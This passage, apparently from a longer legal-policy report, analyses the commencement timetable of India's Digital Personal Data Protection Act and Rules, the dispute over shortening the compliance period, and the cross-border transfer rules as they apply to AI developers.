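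The framework also uses differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated random noise to a computation. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With a small ε, the model reveals very little about any individual but is usually less accurate.

MeitY's reasons overlap with IAMAI's. The handbook warns that without such a framework, Indian start-ups would struggle to innovate and large companies would gain more of the market. However, IAMAI's request was about the ordinary web text that a developer needs to train a general chatbot, and the handbook offers start-ups different data. De-identified loan records could help a start-up build a credit model, and hospital scans could help it build a diagnostic one, but neither can replace web text for training a general chatbot.

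Joining the framework would also not settle the legal position of the institutions that supply the data. The handbook rejects simple anonymisation, partly because others may be able to re-identify people after a hospital has removed their names. If re-identification is possible, the records are still personal data, and the hospital needs consent or another basis in the Act before letting anyone train on them.

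## When the law takes effect and when data may leave India

Companies' duties under the Act had not begun when IAMAI asked for its AI exemption in August 2025, and still had not begun in early December 2026. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Commencement of provisions of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2025) brings the Act into force in three stages, and Rule 1 of the ministry's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) staggers the Rules to match.

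### The three stages

The first stage, in November 2025, brought into force the definitions, the sections that set up the Data Protection Board, and the government's power to make rules. It also amended the Right to Information Act, which now lists "information which relates to personal information" as something officials need not disclose. Critics say this change, which already applies, weakens the right to information.

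The second stage, in November 2026, concerns consent managers. These are companies registered with the Board that run platforms where people can give, review and withdraw their consent to many organisations. A consent manager must be incorporated in India, have a net worth of at least ₹2 crore and be unable to read the data that passes through its platform. Registration opened formally but not in practice, because applications go to the Board, which still had no members.

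Nearly everything else begins in May 2027, including the need for consent or another legal ground, the rights of data principals, the transfer rules and the fines. The public-data exclusion starts on the same day. Courts have already been referring litigants to the Board, according to *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026). Even if its seats were filled, the Board could not hear their complaints until its power to do so begins in May 2027.

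Sources give three different days for this last stage. The 18 months run from the notification's publication in the Official Gazette, which the official copy of the Act on India Code dates to 13 November 2025. The main duties therefore begin on 13 May 2027. Khaitan & Co's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (2025) and Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* both give that date. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* (2025) counts from 14 November and gives 14 May, and the Press Information Bureau also dates the Rules to 14 November. Mondaq's *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act* gives 12 May, probably because that is the last day of the 18 months. The official copy is the best authority, and a company that is ready on 13 May will be on time even if the 14th is correct.

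Until then, section 43A of the Information Technology Act and rules from 2011 remain in force, as Khaitan & Co explains. Section 43A requires a company to compensate people for losses caused by its negligence in securing sensitive personal data, such as passwords or health records. The 2011 rules do not treat information freely available in the public domain as sensitive, so they offer little protection against scraping. Section 43A ceases to apply in May 2027, and the new Act does not replace it with another right to compensation.

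The start date also affects data that developers already hold, because storage counts as processing. A developer that still has a scraped collection in May 2027 will need a legal ground for keeping any data in it that the Act covers. Under section 5(2), companies that obtained consent before that date can keep processing the data until the person withdraws consent, provided they send her a notice as soon as is reasonably practicable. This provision does not cover developers that never had consent. They could finish training before the deadline and delete the collection, but they could not reuse it for the next model.

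### IAMAI's request for 24 months

In its March 2025 comments on the draft Rules, IAMAI asked for 24 months to comply, according to Storyboard18's *IAMAI urges MeitY for 24-month implementation period of DPDPA Rules* (2025). It argued that large companies have the lawyers and engineers to handle the work, while start-ups and small businesses would have to divert money from growth. It also objected to verifying the identity of every user's parents. The final Rules kept parental verification, although Khaitan & Co notes that companies need not check that the adult is related to the child.

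The point about small businesses has some support. *Consent Fatigue, MSME Strain, and AI Hurdles* (Nagar, 2025) quotes the president of the India SME Forum, who said that in a survey of its roughly 100,000 members only 2.5% understood the Act. The Forum is itself a business lobby, and the figure comes from an internal study. If it is even roughly right, most small firms need the law explained to them, and another six months would not do that.

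MeitY gave companies 18 months to comply. BSA, the software trade body, points out that the EU allowed two years for the GDPR and Brazil nearly two for its own law. This comparison supports IAMAI's position only if the time is counted from the Rules rather than the Act. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, so by May 2027 companies will have known their main duties for three years and nine months. However, they had to wait until November 2025 for the practical details, some of which were new.

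### The proposal to shorten the period

On 22 January 2026, about ten weeks after issuing the timetable, MeitY proposed speeding it up. It made the proposal to Meta, Google, YouTube, Apple and other companies, according to the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. Under the original timetable, each provision below would take effect after 18 months.

| Provision | What it covers | Proposed wait |
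|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | Conditions on sending data abroad | None |
| Rule 13(5) | The committee that advises which data must stay in India | None |
| Rule 23 | Government demands for information from companies | None |
| Section 17(2) | Exemptions for state agencies and for research | None |
| Rule 8(3) | Keeping data and logs for at least a year | 3 months |
| Rest of Rule 13 | Other duties of significant data fiduciaries | 12 months |

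The ministry's follow-up email seems to have gone further. Storyboard18 quotes it as proposing 12 months for "the obligation on Data Fiduciaries", which could mean the duties of every company, not only those of significant data fiduciaries. If so, the consent requirement would have started in November 2026.

In its presentation, MeitY justified starting the rules on transfers and data classification immediately by saying they did not require significant infrastructure upgrades. That is true of forming the government committee, which costs companies nothing, but obeying an order based on the committee's advice could be expensive. BSA says that confining one category of data to India while keeping it connected to a company's wider systems takes significant technical work.

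The ministry's reason doesn't apply to Rule 8(3), which requires companies to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, even if the user deletes her account. This rule was not in the draft, so companies first saw it in November 2025. A chatbot company might have had three months to build a system for retaining chats that its users thought they had deleted. BSA adds that the rule does not specify which categories of data companies must keep, and that storing more data increases the security risks to people.

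Takshashila attributes the proposal to India's fast-growing data economy and recent data breaches. Yet its list includes neither the rule on security safeguards nor the one on reporting breaches. Most of the listed changes would have given the government its powers before people gained their rights. BSA objected to Rule 23 on similar grounds, because the government could have demanded information to enforce an Act whose main provisions did not yet apply.

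IAMAI and the start-up body Empower India formally asked MeitY not to shorten the compliance period. They warned that doing so would strain businesses and disrupt operations (Sharma, 2026, *Don't cut DPDP compliance period*, Hindustan Times). BSA, a separate group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argues in its letter that a cloud provider cannot know which of its customers the government will designate as significant, so it can start preparing only after the designation. The provider would then have less time than its customer.

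The government does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Officials said at the time that they had made no final decision and were collecting views before proposing any formal amendment. In September 2026 a status list of MeitY's rules still marked Rules 8, 13, 15 and 23 as "upcoming". Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026) quotes an official at the State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, as saying that month, "we have time till May 2027". Mohan's *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test* (2026) reports that other lenders were still preparing at the end of November, more than two weeks after a 12-month deadline would have passed.

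IAMAI therefore kept the 18 months, though not the 24 it had first asked for. It is hard to tell whether its letter affected the outcome. Much of the industry also objected, and the ministry, which had not yet appointed the regulator, may have had its own reasons to wait.

### When data may leave India

Section 16 lets companies send personal data to any country unless the government has issued a notification restricting transfers to it. European law instead requires an official finding that the destination protects data adequately, or a safeguard such as standard contract clauses, according to the Data Security Council of India's *FAQs on Cross-Border Flow of Data* (2025). Stricter Indian laws still apply, so a bank or insurer must also follow its own regulator's rules.

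Rule 15 adds a second control by allowing transfers only if the company meets any requirements the government sets about making the data available to a foreign state or a body it controls. The government can set these requirements for everyone or for a single company. Khaitan & Co warns that they could conflict with foreign surveillance laws. An Indian company might promise to keep its customers' data from foreign agencies and then find that its American cloud provider has received a lawful demand for it.

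Rule 13(4) applies only to significant data fiduciaries. The government can, on a committee's recommendation, specify personal data that they must not send abroad, along with the traffic data about its movement. The committee must include MeitY officials and may include officials from other ministries, but the rule does not require any members from industry or the public. Commentary from before November 2025 uses the draft numbering, in which Rule 15 was Rule 14 and Rule 13(4) was Rule 12(4). The renumbering may be why Storyboard18 described Rule 15 as the rule on research.

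Parliament has more say over the country list than over the other two controls. Section 41 requires the government to lay notifications under section 16 before both Houses, which can change or annul them. Section 41 does not mention orders under Rule 15 or the list of data that must stay in India.

The maximum fine for sending data to a restricted country is the general limit of ₹50 crore, not the ₹250 crore given in DSCI's guide, because the Act's schedule has no entry for section 16, which covers these transfers. A significant data fiduciary that breaks Rule 13(4) could be fined more, up to ₹150 crore.

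As far as the public record shows, by early December 2026 the government had not restricted transfers to any country, specified any data that must stay in India or designated any significant data fiduciary. DSCI found no list of restricted countries in November 2025, and Deccan Chronicle's *DPDP Act Allows Free Overseas Transfer of Data* (2026) quotes a privacy lawyer saying the same in June 2026.

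### IAMAI's objections and the case for control

IAMAI told MeitY in March 2025 that limits on transfers could hold back data-driven business, citing "the substantial GDP contribution from outsourcing and digital export related activities". The Act already addresses much of the concern about outsourcing. Section 17(1)(d) exempts an Indian company from section 16's transfer limits, and from most other duties, when it processes data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign client. The company must still keep the data secure. For example, a firm in Hyderabad that labels German users' chats for a German developer can send them back without being subject to the transfer limits.

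The objection is stronger for companies that handle Indians' data on foreign servers. According to Nagar, IAMAI also argued that limits on transfers would raise compliance costs and isolate Indian companies from the global data economy. NASSCOM, the software industry's main association, doubted that keeping data in India would give people any meaningful extra protection. That doubt is fair if the aim is to stop hackers, since a badly secured server in Mumbai is no safer than a well-secured one in Frankfurt.

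The wording of Rule 15 suggests the government is at least as worried about foreign states. Once data is on a server abroad, the authorities there can demand it, and the Board will find it harder to inspect the equipment or summon the staff. Two consultants who oppose the localisation rule still accept, in an opinion article for ThePrint (2025), that India should be able to deny data to adversaries.

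They object that the rule treats every country the same. Section 16 lets the government single out a hostile state, but the localisation rule would keep the specified data from allies too. They add that if health records are too sensitive to leave India, it makes little sense to stop a large hospital chain from exporting them while a small clinic still can. The government could answer that size matters, because a hundred million people's records are far more useful to a foreign intelligence service than a clinic's files.

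The consultants also argue that the rule goes beyond the Act. Section 16 refers only to countries, and the Act does not sort personal data into categories. However, section 10 lets the Rules impose "other measures" on significant data fiduciaries if those measures are consistent with the Act. Section 16 also does not guarantee that all other transfers will be unrestricted, so a court could accept either view.

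Much therefore depends on which companies the government designates. Section 10 lists factors for it to consider, including the volume and sensitivity of a company's data and risks to electoral democracy and state security. Designated companies must appoint a data protection officer based in India and carry out an impact assessment and an audit every year. They must also check that their technical measures, including algorithmic software, are unlikely to endanger people's rights. Storyboard18 expects the government to designate the major technology companies.

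IAMAI called the criteria vague and asked that companies get a hearing before designation. That seems a modest request, since the Act already gives a company a hearing before the Board fines it or the government blocks its service. The Act provides no hearing before designation, which could force a company to rebuild its systems, and the final Rules did not add one.

### Two developers compared

Suppose a start-up in Pune runs a chatbot for Indian users and wants to fine-tune its model on their chats at a data centre in Singapore. The Act covers the collection, which takes place in India, and the fine-tuning, which is connected with offering a service to people in India. The start-up needs its users' consent to fine-tuning, but those users can't consent for the people they write about. If a user describes her sister's illness, the sister is also a data principal, and no one has asked for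 her consent.

Section 16 allows the transfer to Singapore unless the government has restricted transfers there, and the start-up has no express duty to tell users which country their chats will go to. Rule 15 would matter if the government had set conditions, for instance on using a data centre that a foreign state controls. Rule 13(4) would require the start-up to fine-tune the model in India only if the government had designated the start-up and put chats on the list of data that must stay in the country.

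If the government later restricted data transfers to Singapore, the start-up might have to move the chats elsewhere. The Act does not specify whether the start-up would also have to move a model that had memorised some of the chats.

A developer in California that scrapes Indian forums to train its own model is outside the Act, and so outside the transfer rules, if it offers nothing to people in India. If it sells the model in India, the Act probably applies, because section 3 covers processing connected with "any activity related to" offering goods or services there.

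It is less clear whether the Californian developer has made a transfer at all. Section 16 restricts a transfer "by a Data Fiduciary" to another country, but this developer collects the pages from abroad, and the forum answers its request as it would any reader's. If answering counted as a transfer, any Indian website that showed personal data to a reader abroad would be making one. The Pune start-up may therefore face transfer rules that its rival avoids, which supports IAMAI's worry about competitiveness. There is still a reason to treat the two companies differently, because the start-up's chats were private and the forum posts were public.

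Neither developer has to follow the transfer rules for data within the public-data exclusion, such as what a blogger reveals about herself. Section 16 does not apply to that data, and Rule 15 covers only data processed "under the Act". Rule 13(4) lacks that phrase, but a rule cannot apply more widely than the Act that authorises it. Both developers could send the blogger's posts anywhere, even to a country the government had restricted. A restriction would do little to keep the posts from a hostile state, which could scrape them itself.
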